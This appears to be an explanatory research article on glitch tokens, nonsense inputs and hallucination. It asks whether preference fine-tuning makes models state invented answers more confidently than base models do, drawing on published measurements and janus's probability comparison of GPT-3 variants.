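# Does preference fine-tuning make language models confabulate more fluently about degenerate inputs?

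## Base models, fine-tuned models and input that means nothing to them

Large language models are programs that write text one small piece at a time. Developers first train them to predict existing text, then train them further to answer questions in a way people like. Preference fine-tuning is the part of this further training that uses judgments of which of two answers is better. It shapes how a chatbot sounds and may also affect how it responds to meaningless input.

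In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it answered "distribute". OpenAI seems to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023. Similar strings led a related version of GPT-3 to reply "I can't hear you" or to insult the person asking. A user could read "I can't hear you" as confusion, but nothing in "distribute" warns them that the answer is wrong.

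We can't tell from this example whether training on human preferences produced that confidence, because both models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The useful comparison, though harder than it sounds, is with the same model before any fine-tuning, on the same input.

### From continuing text to answering questions

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own entry in a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model. A base model may continue a question instead of answering it. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a base model asked for the capital of France may reply "What is the capital of Germany?", because on the web one quiz question usually follows another.

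Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is normally the next step. Developers give the model example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in them until the model's output has the same form.

Preference fine-tuning then uses comparisons between answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers from the model, and a reward model learns to predict their rankings. Further training pushes the language model toward answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

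Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is often the last training stage. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, a rule-based checker replaces the learned reward model and rewards the language model when, for example, its solution to a math problem matches the known one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes SFT followed by preference tuning and then reinforcement learning.

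Chat models also come with a chat template, a set of fixed markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that the model is still continuing a sequence of tokens. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

### Four kinds of degenerate input

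"Degenerate input" is input that gives a model, fine-tuned or not, little or nothing to answer from. The term covers rather different situations.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is an under-trained token, also known as a glitch token. It is one of the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that some of these entries came from online-shop back ends, Reddit threads and gaming logs, and that much of this material was left out of the more carefully selected text used to train the models. If so, some tokens in the vocabulary would hardly ever have appeared in training.

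An invented term is made of familiar pieces but refers to nothing. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 such terms and names. For instance, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with it to get "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

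Incoherent questions can be obvious ("How much does red weigh?") or well disguised. BullshitBench, a test that the model-comparison platform Arena describes, has 100 disguised questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics and look legitimate but make no sense.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about images with the images removed. Some models described the missing images anyway, including details such as the license plates on cars.

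Of these inputs, only the under-trained token is hard for the model to read. The user sees a string of letters, but the model receives a single vocabulary entry with almost no learned meaning, so it may be unable to repeat or spell the string, even though the request has a right answer. When asked about "entermolecule chemistry", the weight of red or an absent X-ray, the model can process every word, but there is nothing to know or see, and the best reply points this out. A model could handle one of these situations well and the other badly, so results about under-trained tokens don't necessarily apply to made-up diseases.

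The boundary between degenerate inputs and ordinary hard questions is blurry. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions with false premises or missing facts, such as how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. That question makes sense, but like a question about a missing image, it can lead the model to make up the missing information.

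### What "more fluent" could mean

Researchers usually call all this "hallucination", a word that now covers most of the ways a model can be wrong. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own work had done so.

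"Confabulation" is a more precise term. Clinically, it means a false account that fills a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. For language models, it can mean invented content stated as if it were known. Some researchers define it more narrowly, but in different ways. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that persist however the question is rephrased, with the model never giving the right answer or admitting uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applies it to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a model's output. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

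Those two definitions can classify the same response to degenerate input differently. Suppose a model produces the same bogus account of entermolecule chemistry every time, however the user phrases the question. That is clearly a confabulation by Kim and colleagues' definition, but not by the seed-based one, because nothing about it is arbitrary. The broad definition is safer, since fine-tuning might well make inventions more repeatable, and the seed-based definition would then miss part of the effect in question.

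The alternative to confabulating is abstaining, which means declining to give a definite answer. A model can abstain by admitting ignorance, naming the fault in the question or asking for missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues measure this mainly by abstention recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstains.

The simplest thing to count when testing whether one model confabulates more fluently than another is how often each invents information. Jung and Gonen treat any information about a nonexistent concept as hallucination, which makes scoring easy but a little harsh. One of their generated terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a reader could reasonably guess that the phrase means a skin inflammation caused by it.

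Hedged replies need to be counted separately, because "I'm not certain, but this may refer to..." warns the user in a way that a flat definition does not. Scoring schemes treat such replies differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count expressions of uncertainty or caveats as abstention. Arena gives a middle grade, between clear pushback and accepted nonsense, to replies that flag some problem with a question but still engage with it. The same replies from a model that hedges a lot could therefore earn an excellent score on one test and a mediocre score on another.

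Specificity and coherence are harder to score, but they affect whether people believe an answer. A license plate number, for example, is more persuasive than "a car". Asadi and colleagues count a description of a missing image as a mirage only if it expresses no uncertainty and doesn't acknowledge that the scene is hypothetical. A higher mirage rate could therefore mean that a model invents more or that it hedges less, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

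Finally, a model's answers to the same question may or may not agree across repeated samples. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro the same questions about nonexistent medical images with 200 different seeds each, which shows how the invented diagnoses are distributed. A user who gets the same answer twice will naturally take it for knowledge. But a confident tone doesn't show that repeated answers would agree, because a model can give twenty incompatible diagnoses with equal assurance.

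The suspicion about preference fine-tuning consists of three claims: fine-tuned models invent content more often than base models do, they show less doubt when they invent it, and the preference stage, rather than SFT or RLVR, causes the difference.

Evidence for one of these can be evidence against another. Imagine that a base model makes up answers to 80 of 100 nonsense questions and hedges on 40 of them, while its fine-tuned version makes up answers to 50 and hedges on none. Fine-tuning has cut invention by more than a third. It has also raised the number of confident inventions from 40 to 50. (Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is a related but separate matter.)

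### Why base models make awkward controls

Language models can confabulate without preference training. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker asked the original GPT-3, a base model, a series of absurd questions in a question-and-answer format. When asked how to sporgle a morgle, it replied, "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't know how to call a question nonsense or admit ignorance.

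Nick Cammarata of OpenAI objected that GPT-3's handling of nonsense depended on the text before the conversation. GPT-3 was predicting what the AI in the script would say, and nothing in Lacker's script suggested that this AI would challenge a question. He added an opening in which a brilliant AI answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real". *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested a longer version of that prompt, and GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions.

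GPT-3 also flagged 7 of 36 sensible questions as nonsense. Five of those were about things it could not have known, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected from a similar prompt that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. The Cleopatra question fits that suspicion. Other misfires point to surface matching. GPT-3 also dismissed the question of why Hawaii has so many rainbows, because one of the nonsense examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

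Whatever the cause, GPT-3 gave a confident, absurd answer after one prompt opening and a dismissive one after another, with the same weights. A base model's rate of confabulation therefore depends on the prompt, so researchers can make base models appear to confabulate rarely or often by choosing different prompts.

The outputs are also hard to interpret. If a base model follows a question about entermolecule chemistry with three more exam questions, it has continued an exam rather than declined to answer. If it trails off into gibberish, that may be the most likely continuation of a strange document rather than an expression of confusion. If it stops, it may only have predicted that the document ends there. Even "I don't know" could be a plausible next post in a forum thread.

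Automatic grading has the same problem. Jung and Gonen's formula counts every reply that isn't an abstention as a hallucination, while Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as refraining from directly answering. Those three extra exam questions make no claim about entermolecule chemistry, and they don't answer the question either, so a judge could grade them as a hallucination or as an abstention.

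One way around this is to look at probabilities instead of finished text. Asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 with Cammarata's prompt gave about 36% to the first word of "yo be real" and 17.5% to the next most likely word, which led to a made-up number. If a base model reliably gives more probability to an objection when a question is nonsense, and this shift is much smaller for odd but sensible questions, that is better evidence that it detects nonsense than any single reply. This test still depends on the prompt giving the model an objection to make.

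Base models have usually had little or no training on the chat template's markers, so including them gives the base model something unfamiliar on top of the degenerate input. Leaving them out is fairer to the base model but may remove the behavior under study from the fine-tuned one. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites earlier comparisons of base and fine-tuned models which suggest that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at those marker tokens.

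Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot can't show that the preference stage is responsible for confabulation, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone might teach a model to answer everything if every example it imitates contains an answer. PhantomBench doesn't help, since Jung and Gonen tested only the instruction-tuned versions of their models. Researchers need copies of one model saved before and after each stage, which a few developers now release.

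*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 such checkpoints from Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model. Six of them went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, skipping SFT and DPO. SFT for the ordinary chat model, however, began from a reasoning model that had already been through SFT, so comparing that chat model's SFT checkpoint with the base model measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT.

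## How a model reads a token it was hardly trained on

Preference training changes how a model answers, but an under-trained token causes trouble earlier, when the model turns the user's text into numbers. The model may therefore start its answer without a usable representation of that token.

### How a token ends up without training

Before a model processes any text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a smaller collection of text than the one they later use to train the model. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with a vocabulary of single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new one, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text therefore gets its own token, even if it rarely appears in the model's training text.

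A single document can be enough to add a token to a tokenizer's vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found the sources of some odd tokens in StarCoder2, a family of programming models whose developers published the tokenizer's data. Several came from one document that repeated a long string of dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a kind of Swiss German, came from a file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

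BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because it builds long entries out of shorter ones and keeps both. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" as a step toward " TheNitromeFan", which looks like a username. Whenever the full name appears, the tokenizer uses the longer entry, so the model is hardly ever trained on the shorter one.

Reusing another model's tokenizer makes the mismatch worse. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B built its tokenizer from the same dataset they used to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens among 993 suspects. OLMo v1.7 reuses that tokenizer, and they confirmed nearly 18% of its suspects as under-trained. The same string can also be degenerate input for one model and ordinary input for another. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed their test in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself.

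### What training does to an entry that never appears

Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model looks up when the token appears in its input. The numbers usually start random, and training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. If a token never appears in the input, no prediction depends on its embedding, so the predictions provide no basis for adjusting it.

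Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every training step, so the embedding of a token absent from the training data drifts toward zero. Without weight decay, the embedding stays at its random starting value.

The model also needs a vector (a list of numbers) for each token when it chooses what to write next. It condenses the text so far into a vector *h*, scores each token *j* by multiplying *h* with that token's output vector *w_j*, and converts the scores into probabilities *p_j*. If the correct next token is *y*, a simplified training step of size η changes every output vector as follows:

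*w_j* ← *w_j* − η (*p_j* − [*j* = *y*]) *h*

The bracket equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Each update moves the correct token's output vector toward *h* and every other token's vector away from it, and the vectors of more probable tokens move further away. A token that is absent from the training text is never correct, so its vector only moves away. This teaches the model not to write the token, but nothing about what the token means. Land and Bartolo point out that all absent tokens go through similar updates, so their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction.

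A token absent from training has no learned meaning, whether the model keeps separate input and output vectors (untied embeddings) or uses one set for both (tied embeddings). With untied embeddings, the model reads the token as a vector that is close to zero or more or less random. With tied embeddings, it reads a vector that output updates have repeatedly changed during training and that resembles the vectors of other absent tokens.

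Rumbelow and Watkins suggested in a follow-up to their original post that the embeddings of most glitch tokens stay very close to their starting values. In the smallest GPT-2 model and in GPT-J, the glitch tokens were unusually close to the average of all embeddings, but in the largest GPT-2 model they tended to be as far from it as possible. Their hypothesis fits GPT-J, which has untied embeddings, but it fits GPT-2 less well because tied embeddings would have moved even if the tokens had never appeared.

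Under-trained tokens are a different problem from unfamiliar strings. Rumbelow and Watkins showed GPT-J three examples of a string being repeated, then gave it a new string to repeat. It repeated all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. The tokenizer normally splits a nonsense string into several well-trained tokens, which the model can copy one by one.

### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

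These leftovers of training make under-trained tokens fairly easy to find. Land and Bartolo first set aside entries that ordinary text can't produce and entries that hold only part of a character. They then ranked the rest by how untrained their vectors looked. For models with untied embeddings, they measured the length of each input vector, since a length near zero suggests that only weight decay has acted on it. For models with tied embeddings, they averaged the vectors of some tokens known to be unused, called the average *u*, and calculated each token's cosine distance from it:

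distance = 1 − (*w_i* · *u*) / (‖*w_i*‖ ‖*u*‖)

A small distance means that the token's vector points the same way as those of unused tokens.

Land and Bartolo tested the top 2% of each ranking, because a suspicious vector doesn't prove that the model behaves badly. They used repetitive prompts that make a model almost certain to produce the tested token if it is an ordinary one. If the token's probability stayed below 1% in every prompt, they counted the token as confirmed.

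The method could be checked on OLMo v1.7 because data on how often each token appeared in its training text was available. The method's measures closely tracked those counts. Running the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens produced 191 failures, compared with 175 when only the top 2% were tested, so the shortcut missed few of the tokens that the full test caught.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary |
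|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The typical share was between 0.1% and 1%. The highest figures are probably too low, because testing only the top 2% capped every model's share at about 2%. For Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested tokens failed, which suggests that many more would have failed further down the ranking.

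Newer models still have glitch tokens. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, recovered a well-known Chinese one from the output vectors of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B without running the model. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite user reports of others in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested the full vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two versions of Gemma 4, and classed 12% to 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens.

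That doesn't mean the problem has grown more than tenfold, because Tang and colleagues include any token if a model fails to repeat it exactly, spell it out or give its length in characters, and models can fail at spelling and counting even with familiar tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used a similar three-part test and found that glitch tokens made up 2% to 3.4% of the text in three popular chat and instruction datasets, averaged across seven models. Tokens that common can't all be rare in training, so Land and Bartolo's stricter count is the better guide to how many tokens a model has barely learned.

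### What the model reads instead

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a catalogue from January 2025, gives the most vivid account of what happens to these tokens. Its author removed entries with nonstandard characters from DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary and asked the model twice to repeat each of the remaining 70,698. The author then sorted the failures by hand and explored some further in both V3 and r1, the reasoning model built on V3.

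Fragments were the easiest to explain. Asked to repeat "CHANTABILITY", the model wrote "MERCHANTABILITY", and "VERTISEMENT" became "ADVERTISEMENT" and "reeNode" became "TreeNode". The model had presumably seen these tokens only at the end of a longer word, so it treated each one as the whole word. This misreading is mild and would often do no harm in a real conversation.

The model's responses to "Nameeee" were much stranger. It repeated the token as an arrow, an emoji or "MR". When asked who "John Nameeee" was, it read the name as John McCain, John the Baptist or "John MP3", among others. When asked for "Nameeee plus Nameeee", it read the phrase as "one plus one" or "¼ plus ¼". The surrounding words narrowed the choice of substitute but did not determine it.

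A few tokens, such as "referentziak" and "Kapunoang", seemed completely blank. The model replaced them with nothing, with a copy of the previous word, or with a random word that fit the context. The author suspects that they rarely or never occurred in the training text. An embedding vector close to zero would explain the behavior. A model's layers repeatedly mix information from neighboring tokens into each position, so if the token itself contributes almost nothing, its neighbors determine what ends up there. This is a guess, because the author hadn't yet examined the embeddings.

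Other tokens kept part of their meaning. "Kasarangang" means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and the model sometimes read it as "temperature" or "°C". The author attributes this to Cebuano Wikipedia, which often uses the word when describing temperatures. "Everydaycalculation" became "percentcalc" or "VisualFractions", names that also suggest math education. So a token can have enough training for the model to recognize the general topic but not the exact word.

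One person compiled the catalogue in about a day, and it doesn't include how often each kind of misreading occurs. The answers also come from DeepSeek's chat service, which uses fine-tuned models, so a base model might respond differently to the same tokens. But the catalogue does show that a model can fail to read a token in several ways. A model that misreads a fragment has one obvious wrong answer to give, but it can read a blank token as almost any word.

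### Whether anything signals the gap

A model can misread a token without any internal sign of the error. Every token enters the model as a vector of the same size, and later layers do the same arithmetic on all of them. If the vector for "CHANTABILITY" leads to the same internal state as "MERCHANTABILITY", later layers have nothing to compare that state with.

Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, about "TheNitrome", and it responded fluently about curry dishes. When they put a space after "The", the tokenizer split the name into ordinary pieces and the model answered properly about Nitrome, a game studio. The model therefore already had information about the studio when it gave the first answer.

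Land and Bartolo found that after OpenAI models older than GPT-4o repeated a bad token incorrectly, they sometimes could not distinguish the original string from their own wrong version. We would expect this if the models represented both strings the same way internally.

Models sometimes react as if something were missing. Li and colleagues sorted the failures of seven fine-tuned models into types. Six of the models never said outright that they couldn't do the task, and GPT-4 did so in less than 3% of its failures. But the prompts supplied the start of a cheerful answer ("Of course! Here is the repeated string:"), which left little room for an admission. In 16% to 28% of the failures at repetition, the models echoed the question or asked for clarification. Asked to spell "ContainerGap", for instance, GPT-4 replied that the question didn't seem to contain a string and asked for one, which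 is a good answer for a token that reads as a blank.

There is also evidence of uncertainty in the model's probabilities. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for glitch tokens by measuring the entropy of the model's next-token prediction:

*H* = −Σ *p_i* log₂ *p_i*

The sum runs over every token *i* in the vocabulary, and *p_i* is the probability that it comes next. Entropy is low if the model strongly favors one token and high if it spreads probability across many. It is about 0.08 bits when one token has 99% probability and another has 1%, and about 6.6 bits when 100 tokens are equally likely.

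GlitchMiner searches the vocabulary for tokens that raise the entropy of the model's predictions. It calculates how small changes to a token's embedding would change the entropy and uses this to choose which nearby tokens to test next, so it doesn't have to try every token. In tests on ten models from five families, Wu and colleagues found that it identified glitch tokens more accurately than existing methods, with fewer queries.

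The success of this search is good evidence that many glitch tokens leave the model uncertain, but not that all of them do. A token like "Nameeee" has many substitutes, so it should produce high entropy. "CHANTABILITY" may not, because only one longer word fits. A search for uncertainty could easily miss it, and may have the most trouble detecting the most predictable misreadings.

Glitch tokens also differ from normal tokens inside the network. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) compared the internal activity that the two groups cause in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and found that the gap widened in the later layers. The network may well contain information that a token is unusual, but measuring a difference from outside doesn't show that the model uses it.

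High entropy means that many tokens were possible, but the user sees only the one the model writes. Software that always picks the most probable token will do so even if its probability is 3%. Once the model has written the first piece of a wrong word, the remaining pieces may follow with near certainty, so an answer that begins with something close to a guess can read as a flat statement. If fine-tuning makes confabulation more fluent on these inputs, this is a likely place for the effect to arise, because training could teach the model either to express its initial uncertainty or to continue without mentioning it.

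### What repairs show about where the fault lies

An early repair method, *GlitchProber* (2024), moved unusual internal values toward those typical of normal tokens while the model ran. It fixed about half of the glitch tokens in its tests.

GlitchCleaner adds small trainable branches to some of the model's later layers. The branches have less than 0.1% as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the original model and switch on only if the input contains a known glitch token. Fan and colleagues froze the original weights and trained the branches on glitch tokens paired with correct answers. Across five models, the branches repaired an average of 86.88% of the tokens the models had been unable to repeat, ranging from 69% in Gemma-2b-it to 95% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1.

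That average may overstate the success rate, because the training examples used the same tokens and wording as the test that had identified the failures, so some of the success could come from memorized answers. Tang and colleagues later applied GlitchCleaner to their own ten models and their broader set of failures, and it repaired 70.73%.

Their own method, GlitchPatch, changes the input and leaves the model as it is. For each glitch token, it searches in advance for a sequence of normal tokens that spells exactly the same string. When the glitch token appears in a user's text, the software replaces it with that sequence before passing the text to the model. In one example, a model given the single token "fortawesome" described a fort-building game. Given the replacement tokens, it correctly described an icon library.

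GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across the ten models, ranging from 80.5% to 91%. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the final test used different wordings from the search, so the repairs are unlikely to come from memorizing particular prompts. They also carried over to more realistic tasks. On questions about things whose names contain glitch tokens, average accuracy in five models rose from 43.7% to 69.3%.

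Replacing each glitch token with the two pieces that BPE merged to form it fixed only 38% to 44% of the failures in three models, so the choice of replacement matters a lot. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no replacement because they were so short that no combination of normal tokens could spell them.

Still, GlitchPatch locates the fault better than GlitchCleaner does. A branch added to a late layer can compensate for a bad input even if that layer didn't cause the failure. But if a frozen model handles a string correctly when it is encoded with different tokens, the later layers must already have been able to process it. For most of these failures, the weak point is therefore the vocabulary entry and how the model processes it. Where the model still fails after the swap, it may lack information about the subject or be bad at spelling and counting.

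Preference training isn't needed to produce this fault, since GPT-J failed to repeat most of the glitch tokens without any fine-tuning. Later training doesn't necessarily change the vectors involved, either. Miyashita found that the output vectors of Gemma-2-2B were almost identical before and after fine-tuning, although those of Qwen2.5-1.5B changed substantially. A fine-tuned model can therefore inherit its misreading from the base model and differ mainly in the text it generates next.

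## Base and fine-tuned models given the same under-trained tokens

If a fine-tuned model inherits its misreadings from a base model, the two should make related mistakes about the same token, and any difference in how firmly they state those mistakes should come from the later training. The best direct comparison dates from February 2023, and the models it used are no longer available. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned models to shut down on January 4, 2024, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists the base model's retirement date on Azure as June 14, 2024.

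### Replies from a fine-tuned model

The comparison grew out of work by Rumbelow and Watkins, who tested their glitch tokens mainly on fine-tuned models. They could not control ChatGPT's settings, and the model kept changing, so they ran their main experiment on davinci-instruct-beta, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero, so that it should always pick the most probable one. Then they asked the model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary.

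A script discarded the tokens that the model repeated correctly, which left a few thousand. Rumbelow and Watkins gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible, and discarded the tokens it got right, which left 374. They called 241 of these "merely confused" and the other 133 or so "truly weird". Many of the "merely confused" tokens were pieces of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty".

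The GPT-3 model repeated some of the weird tokens as other words, such as " DevOnline" as "dog" and " Smartstocks" as "Tobi". ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". The number may not be random, because several of these tokens, including " TheNitromeFan", are the usernames of people who posted in a Reddit forum where members count upward, one number per post.

Sometimes the model invented a definition. Asked to repeat " externalTo", it gave a pronunciation for "SpaceEngineers", another glitch token, and said the word means "to make a sound like a frog". It also responded to "StreamerBot" with an insult, "You're a jerk."

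Some of davinci-instruct-beta's replies expressed confusion, such as "I can't hear you" and "I don't understand". Rumbelow and Watkins classified these as "evasion", along with refusals like "I can't say that", although "I don't understand" may be the most accurate reply they collected.

When Rumbelow and Watkins regenerated the reply to "StreamerBot", they often got something like "I don't know what you're talking about" instead of "You're a jerk", even though the reply shouldn't change at temperature zero. They guessed that tiny rounding errors determined the choice between continuations with almost equal probabilities. If so, the insult and the admission of confusion were nearly tied, and a user who saw one couldn't tell that the model had almost produced the other.

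Rumbelow and Watkins chose the weird tokens partly because the replies were insulting, sinister or bizarre, and they didn't count how often each kind of reply occurred. Li and colleagues did, for models including text-davinci-003, a later fine-tuned model from OpenAI. When it failed to repeat a token, it produced random characters 53% of the time, a near-miss in spelling 13% of the time and an unrelated word or phrase only 10% of the time, so replies like "distribute" are not typical. The random characters came from tokens made entirely of punctuation and other symbols.

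Li and colleagues also found that, with no length limit, replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens across their models, compared with 59 for normal tokens. The extra length could come from repetition rather than invention, since Land and Bartolo saw some of OpenAI's older models repeat themselves on such tokens.

### When confusion is a reply to a gap

One reader tried to reproduce these replies in ChatGPT and got the substitutions but none of the insults. Asked what "龍喚士" was, ChatGPT said it didn't have enough information and requested more context. The reader then told it to repeat the original question, and it answered "What is?" ChatGPT had apparently read the token as nothing and was responding sensibly to an incomplete question, rather than reporting trouble with a strange word.

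Another reader asked ChatGPT in Japanese who "ゼウス" (Zeus) was, and it replied that it was ChatGPT. Without the name, the Japanese question can mean "Who are you?" The same kind of gap can lead to a request for clarification or a fluent, irrelevant answer, depending on whether the remaining words still make sense.

"I can't hear you" might have a similar explanation, since it's a natural reply to someone who asks you to repeat an empty string. We can't be sure, because the reader tested ChatGPT and not davinci-instruct-beta. Even so, a count of confused replies would partly measure how the researcher phrased the question.

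ChatGPT had already been through preference training, and it still asked for clarification. So preference training doesn't always make a model invent something instead of showing confusion, at least when the misreading leaves the sentence obviously incomplete.

### The same prompt before and after fine-tuning

Rumbelow and Watkins credit janus, a pseudonymous researcher, with observing that the instruction-tuned models "are particularly deranged" when given these tokens. janus also compared them with base models, but the aim was to work out which base model each fine-tuned one came from by checking whether they made the same strange mistakes.

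In the most informative test, the prompt was an instruction to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" followed by the start of an answer, "The word is '". janus found each fine-tuned model's most probable next token, then looked up that token's probability in the other models. The most probable token was "dis" (the start of "disperse") for text-davinci-002 and "dist" (the start of "distribute") for text-davinci-003.

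| Model | Type | "dis" | "dist" | Entropy, other tokens lumped together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 32.04% | 32.74% | 1.58 bits |
| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuned from code-davinci-002 | 99.99% | 0.0000004% | 0.001 bits |
| text-davinci-003 | Fine-tuned from code-davinci-002 | 0.15% | 99.84% | 0.02 bits |
| davinci | Older base model | 0.04% | 0.003% | Not calculated |

The entropy figures follow from the probabilities. The base model's two leading tokens leave 35.22% for everything else. If we treat all the other tokens as a single option, the entropy is:

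*H* = −0.3204 log₂ 0.3204 − 0.3274 log₂ 0.3274 − 0.3522 log₂ 0.3522 ≈ 1.58 bits

That is almost the maximum for three options. The same calculation gives about 0.02 bits for text-davinci-003, so nearly all of the uncertainty has gone.

Lumping the other tokens together understates the difference in entropy. If the base model's remaining 35.22% were spread evenly over 100 tokens, its entropy would be about 3.9 bits. For text-davinci-003, the remainder is so small that spreading it over the whole vocabulary would add less than 0.003 bits.

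A user who asked the base model twice, with ordinary random sampling, would get the same first token between 21% and 33% of the time. With text-davinci-003, the first tokens would match more than 99% of the time. The fine-tuned model's answer is no more correct, but its consistency makes it look far more like knowledge. At temperature zero, consistency would no longer distinguish the models, because the base model would also pick "dist" every time, even though that token's probability is less than one percentage point above the next most likely token's.

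### What came from pretraining and what fine-tuning added

Both wrong words were already the base model's leading candidates. The older davinci gave "dis" a probability more than 800 times lower than code-davinci-002 did, so they weren't guesses that any language model would make. This is good evidence that the content of the error came from pretraining.

Fine-tuning selected among the candidates that pretraining supplied, and did not just make the model more confident overall. If it had only raised every probability to the same power and rescaled them to add up to 100%, as lowering the temperature does, "dist" would have ranked first in both fine-tuned models, because the base model slightly favored it. In one of them, "dis" ranked first instead. "Dist" did rank first in text-davinci-003, but turning its small lead in the base model into its lead there would have taken a power of about 310.

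The evidence from other model families is weaker. With a similar prompt, text-curie-001 assigned "Go" a probability of 11.91%. The base model curie assigned it 2.79%, and every other base model assigned it less than 0.01%, which again points to a shared origin. text-ada-001 assigned 24.43% to "Re", but its supposed base model assigned that token only 0.30%, slightly more than the 0.20% from the unrelated davinci.

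Davinci-instruct-beta produced most of the strange replies that Rumbelow and Watkins collected. None of the base models janus tested gave its favored token an unusually high probability, but the base model it came from may not have been among them, so we can't tell whether those errors began in pretraining.

These other comparisons are also weak evidence about sharpening. Because janus looked up only the tokens that fine-tuned models favored, a low probability for "Re" in the base model ada doesn't rule out that ada put nearly all its probability on a different token. The code-davinci-002 result doesn't have this problem, because "dis" and "dist" together took up most of the base model's probability, so no other token could have been a strong favorite.

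Some fine-tuned models remained quite uncertain about a glitch token. The favored token got a probability of only 23% in davinci-instruct-beta and 12% in text-curie-001. Still, after looking at both the probabilities and the generated text, janus concluded that fine-tuned models behaved in a much more structured way on these tokens than base models did. The smaller base models' replies varied so much that janus couldn't tell by eye whether they contained the same errors.

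### Which training caused the sharpening

OpenAI documented how it trained these models in an index for researchers, which it has since taken down. Before OpenAI published the index, some people had assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, and at least one researcher had to correct a published analysis.

According to the index, code-davinci-002 was the base model for text-davinci-002. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME ("feedback made easy"), which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI used RLHF for text-davinci-003. The index lists davinci-instruct-beta as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations alone.

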